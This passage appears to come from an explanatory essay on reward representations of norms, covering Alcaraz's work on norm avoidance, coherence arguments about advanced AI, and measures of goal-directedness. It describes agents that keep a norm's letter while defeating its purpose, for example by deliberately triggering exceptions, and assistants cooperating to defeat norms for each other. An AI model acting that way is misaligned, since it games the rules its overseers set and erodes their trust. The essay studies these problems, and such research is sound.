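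Alcaraz (2026), in his doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, studies a related problem he calls norm avoidance, in which an agent follows the letter of a norm but defeats its purpose, for example by deliberately triggering an exception. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some people are thought to have adopted dogs to be allowed outside to walk them. In a version of Pac-Man, the agent must not eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost next to it in self-defence. Because eating ghosts earns points, the agent has a reason to seek out orange ghosts.

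His definition depends on three terms:

- Non-compliance is doing what the norm forbids, whether or not an exception applies.
- A norm is defeated while an exception to it applies.
- A violation is non-compliance with a norm that isn't defeated.

Eating an orange ghost in self-defence is therefore non-compliance but not a violation. It also counts as norm avoidance unless the agent has an excuse. One excuse is that something else defeated the norm and the agent had no compliant way to reach its goal. Another is that the agent defeated the norm while properly pursuing a different goal that it couldn't have reached otherwise. The definition as worded seems to require both excuses, but the test cases accept either. Alcaraz holds an agent responsible for defeating a norm if another available action would have made the defeat less likely.

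He tests three remedies that all use strict priority. The agent learns separate estimates for violations, non-compliance, goals and reward, then compares its actions on each in a fixed order. The table shows how often the agent behaved correctly under each method in six test cases.

| Method | What the agent puts first | Correct cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | reward only | 1 of 6 |
| Lex | avoiding violations, then avoiding non-compliance with norms it defeated itself, then reward | 4 of 6 |
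| Lex-C | the same, but with reaching goals and then general compliance ahead of reward | 5 of 6 |
| Lex-O | the same as Lex-C, but excusing norms it defeated while properly pursuing another goal | 6 of 6 |

In one case, a tram may exceed the speed limit only if it is running late. An agent that maximises reward waits at a stop to pick up more passengers, then speeds to make up the time. All three remedies make the tram leave on schedule. In another case, a car may drive on the pavement if an obstacle blocks the road. The road is blocked, but a longer legal route is available. Lex still uses the pavement, because the car didn't cause the obstruction, while Lex-C and Lex-O take the longer route.

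Lex-C and Lex-O differ in a less clear case. A household may buy electricity from the national grid only if it is short of energy, and it becomes short by sharing some with its neighbours. Lex-C shares the energy but doesn't buy more, while Lex-O does both. Alcaraz considers Lex-O's choice correct, but recommends Lex-C to anyone who disagrees.

Alcaraz built the test cases from the conditions in his definition, and they are tiny environments with no randomness. The perfect score therefore shows that Lex-O carries out the definition in these cases, but not that it would catch avoidance in a larger environment. Someone must also specify which states achieve a goal, which actions break a norm and when an exception applies.

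In the hotel example, the remedies would handle one way of changing the menu but miss another. If the assistant reserves the small room under another name so that only the large one is left, it is responsible for the exception, and Lex would have it book the small room instead. But adding a large room to {small, medium} doesn't trigger an exception, because the medium room is no longer the largest and booking it complies with the norm. Even the first trick could work if two assistants cooperated, each reserving the small room on the other's list. Alcaraz acknowledges that his approach doesn't cover agents that defeat norms for one another.

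Refusing to promise is harder to classify. An assistant that doubts it can keep a promise ought to decline, so it would be wrong to label every refusal as avoidance. It may be better to include in the reward the benefit the promise is meant to secure. If having the medium room is worth 2 to the colleague and the reward counts this in full, promising and keeping the promise earns 1 + 2 = 3, while declining and taking the room still earns 2. If the room is worth only 0.5 to her, keeping the promise earns 1.5, less than declining, and the assistant can reasonably say no.

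## The objection that a fine enough reward fits any behaviour

Rewards that depend on the menu or the history can fit the room norm and promise-keeping, which outcome rewards can't. A sceptic might reply that if a reward can depend on enough detail, every behaviour has some reward that fits it, even breaking every promise, so finding one that fits a norm is no achievement.

### A reward for every policy

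*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2018) gives a simple recipe. For any policy that picks one action after each history h, define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy earns a reward of 1 at every step, and an agent that departs from it earns less, so the policy maximises U. The table applies this method to two assistants that promise to leave the medium room free. One keeps its promise and books the small room, while the other breaks its promise and books the medium room. Both would have booked the medium room if they had declined to promise.

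| History | Total under the promise-keeper's reward | Total under the promise-breaker's reward |
|---|---|---|
| promises, books small | 2 | 1 |
| promises, books medium | 1 | 2 |
| declines, books medium | 1 | 1 |
| declines, books small | 0 | 0 |

Each assistant earns the most under the reward made for it. The recipe works just as well for Shah's examples, which include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter "A". Shah doesn't claim to have invented the recipe.

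Philosophers had already found the same problem in the theory of rational choice. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, retells an example that John Broome published in 1991. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. No outcome reward fits these circular preferences. Maurice explains that cities bore him, mountains frighten him, and he thinks staying at home is cowardly if the alternative was mountaineering. If we split "staying at home" into a cowardly version and an ordinary one, his preferences are no longer circular.

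But the same trick works for people with no such explanation. Filipović describes an investor called Herb who wants only the highest return, yet prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. Splitting "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" makes Herb's preferences as consistent as Maurice's.

Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, applies the point to choices over time. If an assistant books small over medium on Monday and medium over small on Tuesday, an observer can always suppose its preferences changed overnight. Piper concludes that no behaviour could violate the consistency axioms.

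### The objection in premises

The sceptic's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every behaviour has a reward that fits it.
2. A representation that fits every behaviour rules out none.
3. A representation that rules out no behaviour explains none.
4. So recovering a reward representation for a norm is no achievement.

Broome made a similar argument against the view, associated with David Hume, that people may rationally want anything as long as their preferences are consistent. As Mamou (2018) explains in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, if people may distinguish between outcomes however they like, any pattern of preferences counts as consistent, and the view permits them all. Broome's remedy was to limit which distinctions can make two outcomes different, and most later replies do the same.

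### Behaviour that the recipe doesn't capture

Not quite every behaviour has a reward that fits it. The recipe needs a policy that picks one action after each history, so the history has to record whatever the behaviour depends on. If the history leaves out which rooms were free, an assistant that follows the room norm may book the small room or the medium one after the same history, depending on the menu, so the recipe has no single action to reward.

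A fine enough reward also can't require an agent to randomise. When fairness called for a random choice over the last medium room, any reward that made randomising optimal made some fixed choice optimal too. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) traces this limit to expected utility being linear in a policy's probabilities. (Shah mentions an agent that follows a randomly generated list of actions, but the list is fixed once generated, so the recipe covers that agent.) DReST avoids this limit only by linking the rewards of episodes that the agent can't tell apart.

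Finally, the recipe reproduces an agent's behaviour but doesn't capture all of its preferences. An assistant that gives the room norm strict priority violates the continuity axiom, so no single-number utility represents how it ranks gambles. It still takes a definite action in each situation, so a reward of 1 for that action fits its behaviour perfectly.

The objection still applies to the rewards for the room norm and the promise, despite these exceptions. Both norms require definite actions, and their rewards depend on the menu or the promise, so the recipe covers them.

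### Counting the choice functions

A choice function here picks exactly one option from each menu of two or more. With three options there are three pairs and one menu of three, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 choice functions. An outcome reward without ties puts the options in one of six orders, and each order gives a different choice function, so such rewards rule out the other 18. With four options there are six pairs, four menus of three and one of four, which gives 2⁶ × 3⁴ × 4 = 20,736 choice functions.

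| Options | Choice functions | Outcome rewards yield | Menu-conditioned rewards yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 6 | 24 |
| 4 | 20,736 | 24 | 20,736 |
| 5 | about 310 billion | 120 | about 310 billion |

If someone chose at random from every menu that can be formed from four options, their choices would fit some outcome reward with probability 1 in 864. Finding an outcome reward that fits is therefore informative. Finding that none fits is also informative, as with the room norm, which is one of the 18 choice functions on three options that no outcome reward yields. Every choice function fits some menu-conditioned reward, so we learn nothing about behaviour from the fact that such a reward exists.

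Because nothing connects the menus, choices from one also can't be used to predict choices from another. An outcome reward fitted to the three bookings from two-room menus wrongly predicts the small room when all three are free, but the fourth booking can refute that prediction. An observer who assumes only that the assistant has some menu-conditioned reward can't rule out any of the three rooms. With four rooms there are 11 menus of two or more rooms, and even after seeing the bookings from ten of them, this observer has no basis for predicting the last.

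These counts support the second premise if "representation" means the whole family of menu-conditioned rewards. A single reward from that family, with its numbers filled in and no ties, yields one of the 24 choice functions and rules out the other 23. The reward that took 2.5 off the largest of several rooms also predicted a booking from a menu with a suite, even though its designer hadn't used that menu to set the numbers. Shah's recipe can't make such predictions, because it needs the policy's action on a new menu before it can assign a reward there.

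For the same reason, the recipe doesn't help a designer train an assistant. To use it, the designer would already have to know the right action after every history, and could then program those actions directly. The reward with one added bit for promises lets a learning algorithm work out the actions instead. The objection is mostly about explaining behaviour rather than producing it.

### One purchase, two explanations

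*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the practical problem for inferring rewards from behaviour. In its example, a person buys ten apples and then two oranges. One explanation is that the person likes apples more than oranges. Another is that the person has a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly this sequence of purchases, and presumably 0 to everything else. If nothing restricts the utility function, we can't tell from the purchases which explanation is right.

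The two explanations differ in what they predict for the next visit. If the shop has only nine apples left, the taste for apples suggests that the person will buy them. The other explanation assigns 0 to every purchase still possible, so it gives no reason to expect one over another.

Fitting the behaviour more precisely makes the problem worse. Suppose this exact purchase has a probability of 5 per cent if the buyer loves apples but sometimes makes mistakes, and nearly 100 per cent if the buyer has a taste for exactly this purchase. On fit alone, the evidence favours the absurd second explanation by about twenty to one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that Markov rewards already face such ambiguities, and that dropping the Markov restriction adds to them.

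They also cite a 2018 argument by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simpler models doesn't rule out every absurd explanation of behaviour. One such explanation is that a person does everything possible to frustrate their own preferences. An assistant that maximises r makes the same bookings as one that minimises −r, but an observer who settled on −r would conclude that the user hates every room the assistant books.

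This ambiguity also means that an observer can't tell from the bookings alone whether the assistant has a reason to interfere with the hotel's list. The reward with the 2.5 penalty fits all four bookings under the room norm, and it gives the assistant a reason to pay for a large room to be added to {small, medium}. A reward that gives 1 to the right booking on each menu and 0 to the others fits the same bookings. Under that reward, the best booking earns 1 on every menu, so the assistant gains nothing by adding the room.

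### Restating moral theories as maximisation

Moral philosophers have a similar dispute. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best results, while many rival theories forbid certain acts even when those acts would have better results. Some philosophers argue that we can restate every such theory as a requirement to maximise some good, a move called consequentialising.

A rule might forbid you to break a promise even to stop two other people from breaking theirs. If every broken promise counts as −1, whoever breaks it, then breaking yours scores −1 and keeping it scores −2, so maximising the score requires the act that the rule forbids. The ranking fits the rule if it instead counts only your own broken promises. If the rule also forbids you to break one promise today to avoid breaking two tomorrow, your ranking today must count only the promises you break today. The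 rankings then match the rule, but the "good" that people maximise differs from person to person and from day to day.

Defenders of consequentialising can say that it gives rival theories a common form. It shows which goods each theory would have people promote, and it offers a way to extend a rule to risky cases by taking expected values. It also removes an apparent puzzle about how doing what is best could ever be wrong.

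The difficulty is that the philosopher derives the values from the verdicts. A person keeps her promise because she made it, and the philosopher then assigns keeping it a high enough value for the calculation to favour it. The same procedure would restate a rule against wearing green on Tuesdays in terms of values. Baum and colleagues similarly object that a penalty can produce the right verdict for the wrong reason.

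Restatement also has limits. The limit on randomising applies here too, since some theories require people to settle certain conflicts by lot. Moral dilemmas are another limit. Suppose someone has made two promises and can keep only one, and a theory holds that she does wrong whichever she breaks. Maximising would permit at least one of her options, because a finite menu always has an option with the highest value, but the theory permits neither.

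Even a successful restatement doesn't settle the disagreement about promises. If two theories can both take the form "maximise the good", that form can't be a reason to prefer either, and people still have to argue about why broken promises are bad. But the restatement may be enough for a designer who needs only the right verdicts.

### Coherence arguments about advanced AI

The same construction matters for coherence arguments, a well-known family of arguments about AI. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. This person would pay a little to swap an apple for a quince, the quince for a pear and the pear for an apple, ending up with the original fruit and less money. According to coherence arguments, only agents that maximise expected utility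 are safe from such losses. Highly capable AI systems would presumably avoid obvious losses, so we should expect them to maximise expected utility, and many people think such maximisers would be dangerous. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still gives the theorems behind these arguments as one reason to expect agents to behave like maximisers.

Shah replies that the conclusion is empty. If even a twitching robot maximises some expected utility, then learning that an AI system does so gives us no reason to expect it to pursue goals or acquire power. The fruit trader also maximises expected utility, with a utility function that assigns 1 to each of those swaps. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also calls the description trivial when it applies to whole trajectories.

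The axioms rule out little behaviour once outcomes are histories. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that two different actions can then never lead to the same outcome, because each history records which action the agent took. The independence axiom concerns gambles that share a possible outcome, so a choice between two actions can never test it. Shah grants that the theorem constrains behaviour more when outcomes are states of the world, but sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility depends only on those states.

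Shah agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot, and expects a system that maximises an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time. But Shah argues that these conclusions depend on facts about how people build AI systems and don't follow from coherence arguments alone.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour could be coherent but thinks Shah's argument misses two things. Coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. And whether an agent is coherent depends on its actual beliefs and preferences, not only on whether an observer can invent a utility function that fits what it does.

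Grace gives the example of an assistant that signs its user up for a gym at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 a week for extra morning classes, then saves $1 a week by agreeing to go only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and gets nothing more than the $5 membership offered. An observer could suppose the assistant wanted exactly this sequence. But if it really wants the user to have money and a good membership, it has a reason to change how it chooses, and so do its makers. Grace expects such changes to make agents less wasteful and, on the whole, more goal-directed.

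This is a good answer to the inference from "any behaviour fits" to "coherence tells us nothing", but it doesn't settle how much coherence tells us. Grace offers the link between coherence and goal-directedness as a plausible hypothesis, and AI Impacts lists conditions that must hold before pressure towards coherence changes an agent. For example, the agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences, and the likely losses must be large enough to matter. The pressure could be too weak to notice, and humans have remained inconsistent for a very long time. Competition could add to the pressure, since *Math for AI safety* suggests that competition may favour agents that we can model well as maximisers, even if nobody designed them that way.

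Thornley, one of the researchers behind DReST, disputes whether avoiding losses requires maximising expected utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues summarise the debate, which concerns completeness, the axiom that an agent can rank any two options. A user might be unable to rank a small, quiet room against a large, noisy one, even if the small room comes with breakfast. An assistant could swap the small room with breakfast for the large room, then swap that for the small room without breakfast. Neither swap goes against the user's ranking, but the user has lost breakfast and got nothing in return. Johan Gustafsson uses sequences like this to argue that rational preferences must be complete.

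Thornley replies that the assistant can refuse any option worse than one it has already turned down. It then keeps the large room and loses nothing, although the user's preferences are still incomplete and no utility function represents them. The rule doesn't help the fruit trader, which can stop its losses only by refusing a fruit it prefers. So the pressure Grace describes may still work against circular preferences, but it gives an agent much less reason to fill the gaps in an incomplete ranking.

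Thornley's claim that some sensible agents don't maximise any expected utility is compatible with Shah's claim that every agent does, because they are talking about different things. The assistant that keeps the large room is following a policy, so a reward of 1 for each action it takes fits its behaviour. That reward doesn't represent the user's preferences, because it ranks the rooms after each history and the user never ranked them. If "maximises expected utility" means only that some reward on histories fits what the agent does, the conclusion of a coherence argument is true but can't be used to predict anything. If it means that the agent has complete preferences over things like rooms and money, the conclusion would be informative, but the threat of exploitation isn't enough to establish it.

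## Restrictions that give a conditioned reward content

A reward that can depend on any detail of the menu or the history fits every definite behaviour, so it explains something only if we limit which details it can use. A good limit would allow the room norm and the promise but exclude the ranking of the investor Herb, who ranked three car makers' shares in a cycle depending only on which other share was available.

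### Differences that justify a preference

Broome's rule is that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Filipović also describes an equivalent requirement of indifference, under which people may split an outcome however they like but must value the parts equally unless such a difference exists. A designer would give "medium room, booked on a Tuesday" and "medium room, booked on a Wednesday" one entry under Broome's rule, or two entries with the same reward under the indifference requirement, so the day can't affect the booking in either case.

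The rule allows the distinction required for the room norm, because taking the medium room when it is the largest leaves only smaller rooms for everyone else, which is a reason to mind. The rule excludes Herb's case because he wants only a high return, and the return on Fiat shares doesn't depend on what else he could have bought.

It is hard to decide which differences count. For Broome, a difference counts if it changes how good the outcome is. Filipović tests this by changing the story of Maurice, whose preferences between home, Rome and mountaineering are circular. In the new version, Maurice would spend an evening at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly if he had just turned down a trip to see some. If feeling silly counts, it is hard to say why Herb's hatred of holding Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen doesn't. If it doesn't count, Maurice has to ignore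 something that bothers him, for no clear benefit. Filipović concludes that any rule of this kind needs a separate theory of what people may reasonably care about.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hoped rationality was only consistency. It matters less to a designer, who has to decide what the assistant should care about anyway. But two designers with different values could disagree about whether the same bookings fit an acceptable reward.

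Filipović also discusses two attempts to do without such judgements. In 1996 the philosopher James Dreier proposed testing people on choices they could never face. Under the room norm, "medium, not the largest" ranks above "small", and "small" ranks above "medium, the largest". Someone who follows the norm should therefore prefer "medium, not the largest" to "medium, the largest", although no menu offers both. But Herb can pass the same test, since he may well prefer "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen".

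Mamou holds that the outcomes should already include everything the agent finds relevant. This also permits Herb's choices, because the alternatives are relevant to him. If an agent's own interests determine both how to divide the outcomes and how to rank them, the ranking will rarely be inconsistent. Filipović would rather leave the outcomes undivided and accept that requirements such as transitivity hold only in some domains. That may be right about rationality, but it leaves the designer without a reward for the polite bookings.

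### A fixed ranking of properties

Dietrich and List (2013), in *Reason-Based Rationalization*, limit the reward to a stated list of properties, of three kinds:

- An option property belongs to the option on every menu, such as having a sea view.
- A relational property depends on both the option and the menu, such as being the largest of several rooms.
- A context property depends only on the menu or the setting, such as the hotel offering a suite, or the time of day.

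Their model of an agent consists of the properties the agent cares about in each context and a single ranking of sets of properties that applies in every context. The properties the agent cares about can change only when a property of the context changes. From each menu, the agent chooses the option whose set of relevant properties ranks highest.

The room norm needs only size and one relational property, "polite", which means not the largest of several free rooms. The ranking puts every polite room above every impolite one, and otherwise larger rooms first. When small and medium are free, only the small room is polite, so the assistant books it. When all three are free, small and medium are both polite, so the assistant books medium, the larger of the two.

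Dietrich and List prove that, for a given list of properties, an agent's choices fit some model of this kind if and only if they meet two conditions:

1. If two options on a menu have the same listed properties, the agent accepts both or neither.
2. If the properties of some option on a menu are revealed to be at least as good as those of every option there, the agent accepts that option. One set of properties is revealed to be at least as good as another if the agent has accepted an option with the first set when an option with the second was available.

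Suppose rooms 204 and 205 are both medium and the list contains only size and politeness. Condition 1 forbids the assistant to accept 204 and reject 205 when both are free. Under Condition 2, if the assistant accepts only 204 when 204 and a large room are free, it cannot accept only the large room when 205 and a large room are free.

If we add room numbers to the list, both patterns become possible. Context properties can weaken the theory further. If every menu has its own property, such as "the list is small, medium and large", no set of properties appears on two menus, and condition 2 no longer connects the menus. The model's content therefore depends on keeping the list short. Dietrich and List reply that ordinary choice theory also assumes a way of dividing up the options, and that their list makes the assumption explicit.

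Even with a short list, several models can fit the same choices. In an example from Dietrich and List, a character takes any fruit when there is no chocolate, but takes the largest when a chocolate-covered fruit is available, because the smell makes him hungry. He may care about size only when there is chocolate, or he may always care about both size and chocolate but rank fruits by size only when chocolate is present. Dietrich and List prove that a model in which concerns change can always be rewritten as one in which they don't.

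They suggest narrowing the possibilities by comparing options that differ as little as possible. A shopper who takes a large blue T-shirt over a small red one may care about size or colour, so we need a choice between two shirts of the same colour to test whether size matters. To learn whether an assistant avoids the largest room or the most expensive one, we need a hotel where those are different rooms. They also suggest asking people for their reasons, although people may not know what makes them care about different things in different settings.

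### Axioms written for one norm

A narrower approach is to write axioms for a single norm, as Baigent and Gaertner did for never choosing the uniquely largest option. In Bossert and Suzumura's formulation, this second-best rule can use any single ranking of the options, and if several tie for the top, the chooser accepts all of them.

An assistant that always books the smallest room breaks this rule. Under the rule, the choice from each pair is the lower-ranked option, so the assistant's choices from pairs imply that large ranks first, medium second and small third. To follow the rule, the assistant would then have to book the medium room when all three are free.

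Always booking the smallest room fits an outcome reward, but Baigent and Gaertner's rule forbids it. With three options and no ties, the rule yields six of the 24 possible choice functions, one for each ranking. Outcome rewards also yield six, none of which the rule yields. A theory that depends on the menu can therefore rule out as many choice functions as one that doesn't.

The rule suits only a narrow class of cases. Bossert and Suzumura imagine a basket with one apple and one orange, and a guest who prefers apples. Under the rule, she takes the orange, but everyone else at the table may prefer the orange. Taking the second best is polite only if the others share the guest's ranking, as they probably do for slices of cake.

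Bossert and Suzumura's axiom works with any list of forbidden pairs. One option is revealed to be at least as good as another if the agent has chosen it from a menu where the norm permitted the other. If an option is permitted on a menu and is revealed to be at least as good as every option permitted there, the agent must choose it from that menu.

Suppose an assistant books medium from {small, medium, large} but small from {small, medium, suite}. The room norm forbids only the third room on each menu, so neither booking breaks it. But together the bookings violate the axiom, because the first shows that medium is at least as good as small.

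With the room norm's list fixed in advance, only six of the 20,736 choice functions over four rooms pass. But the list may contain any pairs, provided every menu keeps a permitted option, so someone who writes it after seeing the bookings can make any behaviour pass by forbidding every room the assistant didn't book. Bossert and Suzumura don't claim that every such list is a sensible norm, but their axiom doesn't distinguish sensible lists from others.

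### A cap on the number of orderings

Kalai and colleagues consider an explanation of a choice function less meaningful the more orderings it needs. We could turn this into a rule by accepting at most two orderings. With four rooms, the rule would exclude an assistant that makes these bookings:

| Menu | Room the assistant books |
|---|---|
| small, medium, large, suite | small |
| small, medium, large | large |
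| small, medium, suite | medium |
| small, large, suite | suite |

This assistant needs three orderings because no two can explain all its bookings. For every pair of rooms, one of these four menus contains both, and the assistant books a third room from it. If two orderings have different top rooms, neither can explain the booking from the menu that contains both, because each ranks its own top room above the one booked. Two orderings with the same top room also fail, because every room is on some menu from which the assistant books a different room.

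With three rooms, however, two orderings are enough to represent every choice function, so the cap excludes nothing. The number of orderings is informative only with many options, where the norm needs far fewer than the maximum.

The count also doesn't reflect how the agent decides which ordering to use. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a person who acts as morally as possible unless this requires too great a personal sacrifice, in which case they do what is best for themselves. Two orderings explain this person's choices, but they would also explain the choices of someone who switches between them on an arbitrary list of menus.

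Rules that sound similar can need different numbers of orderings. "Book the quietest room, unless it is too small, in which case book the largest" usually needs two. "Book the quietest room if it is quiet enough, and otherwise book the largest" needs only one, which ranks the rooms that are quiet enough first, by quietness, and then the rest by size.

### Values on the final state only

Another restriction limits when the agent can receive a reward. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) considers an agent that moves between states for a fixed time, with no chance involved, and receives a reward only for the state it ends in. Its policy may depend on the time and the current state.

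Suppose a user has a reservation for one of three rooms, and the assistant can swap it for either of the others for free every day until check-in. The assistant never swaps. Suppose also that it maximises a reward r that depends only on the final room. If it starts with the small room, it could end with the medium one but doesn't, so r(small) must be at least r(medium). If it starts with the medium room, it keeps that too, so r(medium) must be at least r(small). The same holds for every pair, so r must be equal for all three rooms.

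The theorem generalises this example. In it, a policy's preferences between two final states are inconsistent if the policy sometimes ends in one and sometimes in the other when it could have reached both. A policy maximises only uniform rewards if and only if such inconsistencies connect all the final states, directly or through a chain.

The restriction to final states is essential because, if the assistant could also earn rewards along the way, a reward of 1 for each day without a swap would make never swapping optimal. The post argues that coherence is informative about agents that try to influence the distant future. Any policy can maximise some reward on its current behaviour, but not every policy can maximise a reward on distant results.

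The restriction also excludes the norms we want to keep. If the final state is just the room, the reward is an outcome reward and can't express the room norm. We could add the earlier menus and promises to the final state, but with a complete record no two histories would end in the same state, so the theorem would be empty again.

Readers of the post raised the related objection that someone still has to choose which distant features of the world count, and that with enough freedom, one can describe almost any system as optimising something far away. The reply was that the argument needs only a notion of distance in space and time, and that a system that carries out long-term plans must behave at least roughly like a maximiser of something distant. Another reader asked why we should expect an advanced AI's values to have this form at all.

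The theorem applies only to agents that know their current state. The post says that the proof extends easily to nearly optimal policies, but that uncertainty about the state "completely destroys" it. The theorem also considers only revealed preferences. If the user can't rank the rooms, an assistant that never swaps loses nothing by keeping the one it has, but the theorem treats that assistant as valuing all the rooms equally.

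### Scoring fit against flexibility

These restrictions differ in how much behaviour they allow. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a simple score that accounts for this, which is the share of the observed data that a model fits minus the share of all possible data that it allows. A model that allows everything also fits everything, so it scores 0.

Suppose 100 travellers each choose one room from every possible menu of two or more rooms drawn from a set of four. Forty choose by a fixed ranking, fifty follow the room norm, and ten do neither.

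| Model | Choice functions allowed, of 20,736 | Travellers fitted | Selten's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| outcome reward | 24 | 40% | 0.399 |
| second best of some ranking | 24 | 50% | 0.499 |
| fixed values, plus one penalty or bonus for the largest of several | 79 | 90% | 0.896 |
| any menu-conditioned reward | 20,736 | 100% | 0 |

The figure of 79 comes from enumerating every order of the rooms' values and every size of penalty or bonus, without ties. The model in the third row includes the norm and, because the penalty can be zero, all the fixed rankings. It allows about three times as many choice functions as an outcome reward, but still less than half of one per cent of the total. For these travellers, the single menu feature is well worth the added flexibility.

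Selten's score treats a near miss as a complete failure, so a traveller who follows a ranking on ten menus but departs from it on the eleventh counts as unfitted. In *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, Drew Fudenberg, Wayne Gao and Annie Liang propose a measure that takes near misses into account. They generate random data, fit the model to it, and divide the model's average error by that of a simple baseline. A result near 0 means the model can fit almost anything, while 1 means it fits random data no better than the baseline.

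With three rooms and all 24 choice functions equally likely, the best-fitting ranking gets an average of 0.75 of the four menus wrong, while guessing gets 2.17 wrong. The restrictiveness of an outcome reward is therefore 0.75/2.17, or about 0.35. Adding a penalty or bonus for choosing the largest room on the menu lowers it to 0.27, and an unrestricted menu-conditioned reward has a restrictiveness of 0.

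Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measure to models of risky choice, play in games and the take-up of microfinance. They found that some models with few parameters are very flexible, so counting parameters isn't a safe substitute for the measure. Both measures depend on which data the researcher considers possible. Including menus that no hotel would offer can make a model look more restrictive than it is in practice.

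### Measuring goal-directedness

Researchers have developed similar measures of whether an AI system is pursuing a goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of predicting a system's actions. One assumes the system tends to choose actions with higher utility, and the other guesses at random. The more the first improves on the second, the more goal-directed the system is with respect to that utility.

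For the room norm, random guessing produces all four correct bookings with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/24. The best outcome reward assigns equal values to small and medium and a much lower value to large. This raises the probability to 1/4, six times the probability from guessing. A menu-conditioned reward raises it to 1, which is 24 times the probability from guessing and the largest possible improvement.

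An unrestricted menu-conditioned reward does this for any definite bookings, so the score is informative only if we first restrict the utilities it may use. MacDermott and colleagues allow for this by defining the measure for one known utility function, for a class of them, or for utilities that depend only on certain variables. In their small grid-world experiments, the score for a known goal fell as they made the agent's actions more random.

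*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, which rejected trivial rewards on whole trajectories, uses a different restriction, sparsity. It tests whether a policy is close to optimal for many sparse rewards, which are zero in most states. Its tests also used toy environments.

Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully models use their abilities when given a goal. They measured each model's ability on parts of a task, then compared its performance on the whole task with what those abilities should allow. Goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, but most of the models weren't fully goal-directed. The researchers supplied the goal instead of searching for a reward that fitted the behaviour, so the emptiness problem didn't arise. For the same reason, the result doesn't show whether the models have goals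 of their own.

### Predicting held-out menus and histories

The most direct test of whether a conditioned reward has content is to fit it to some choices and use it to predict others. With four rooms, a researcher could show an assistant eight menus (all six pairs, {small, medium, large} and {medium, large, suite}) and hold out the other three. Suppose the assistant follows the norm on those eight, booking the smaller room from each pair, medium from {small, medium, large} and large from {medium, large, suite}.

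| Held-out menu | Fixed values plus a penalty for the largest | Best-fitting outcome rewards | Separate number for every menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| small, medium, suite | medium | small or medium | no prediction |
| small, large, suite | large | small | no prediction |
| small, medium, large, suite | large | small or medium | no prediction |

The shared penalty determines all three held-out bookings, even if the researcher doesn't know the rooms' values in advance. The first eight bookings show that large is worth more than medium and medium more than small, and that the penalty is larger than the gap in value each time. Random guessing would have a 1 in 36 chance of getting all three held-out bookings right. Three outcome rewards fit the first eight bookings equally well, but each gets two wrong, and none predicts more than one of the held-out bookings.

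Dietrich and List provide a way to grade how difficult such predictions are. Their most cautious predictor covers only new menus whose options have the same listed properties as those on an old menu. It is correct as long as the agent continues to choose by those properties. A bolder one ignores properties that the agent doesn't care about. For example, it might treat a medium room with a sea view like any other medium room. The boldest also ignores features of the setting that haven't yet changed what the agent cares about, such as the time of day, and it fails if one of them starts to matter. Predicting choices from the three held-out menus above is harder still, because their combinations of rooms are new. It requires applying the same ranking to those combinations and assuming that the ranking is transitive.

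The researcher should choose the features before seeing the held-out bookings. The menus should distinguish rules that would otherwise predict the same bookings, for example by including a cheap large room. Presenting each menu several times would show how much the assistant's bookings vary by chance, since no model can be expected to predict that variation.

To check the procedure, the researcher could replace the assistant with a program that picks one room at random for each menu and always repeats that choice. A free menu-conditioned reward would still fit the eight training menus perfectly, but no reward should predict choices from the other three better than guessing. If one does, information about the held-out bookings has probably leaked into the fit.

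For promises, the researcher should hold out whole histories, because the first half of an episode may reveal how it ends. The training data could contain episodes with no promise, with a promise kept until booking, and with a release from a promise to leave the medium room free. The held-out episodes could involve a promise about the large room, a release followed by a new promise, or ten unrelated requests between the promise and the booking. A reward that depends on whether a promise about the room is in force predicts the choices in all of these episodes, while a table of rewards for complete histories predicts none of them because it has no entries for histories outside the training data.

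If a prediction fails, the researcher can always add a feature that fits the bookings it missed. Testing the new reward requires new menus or histories, because the old ones were used to build it.
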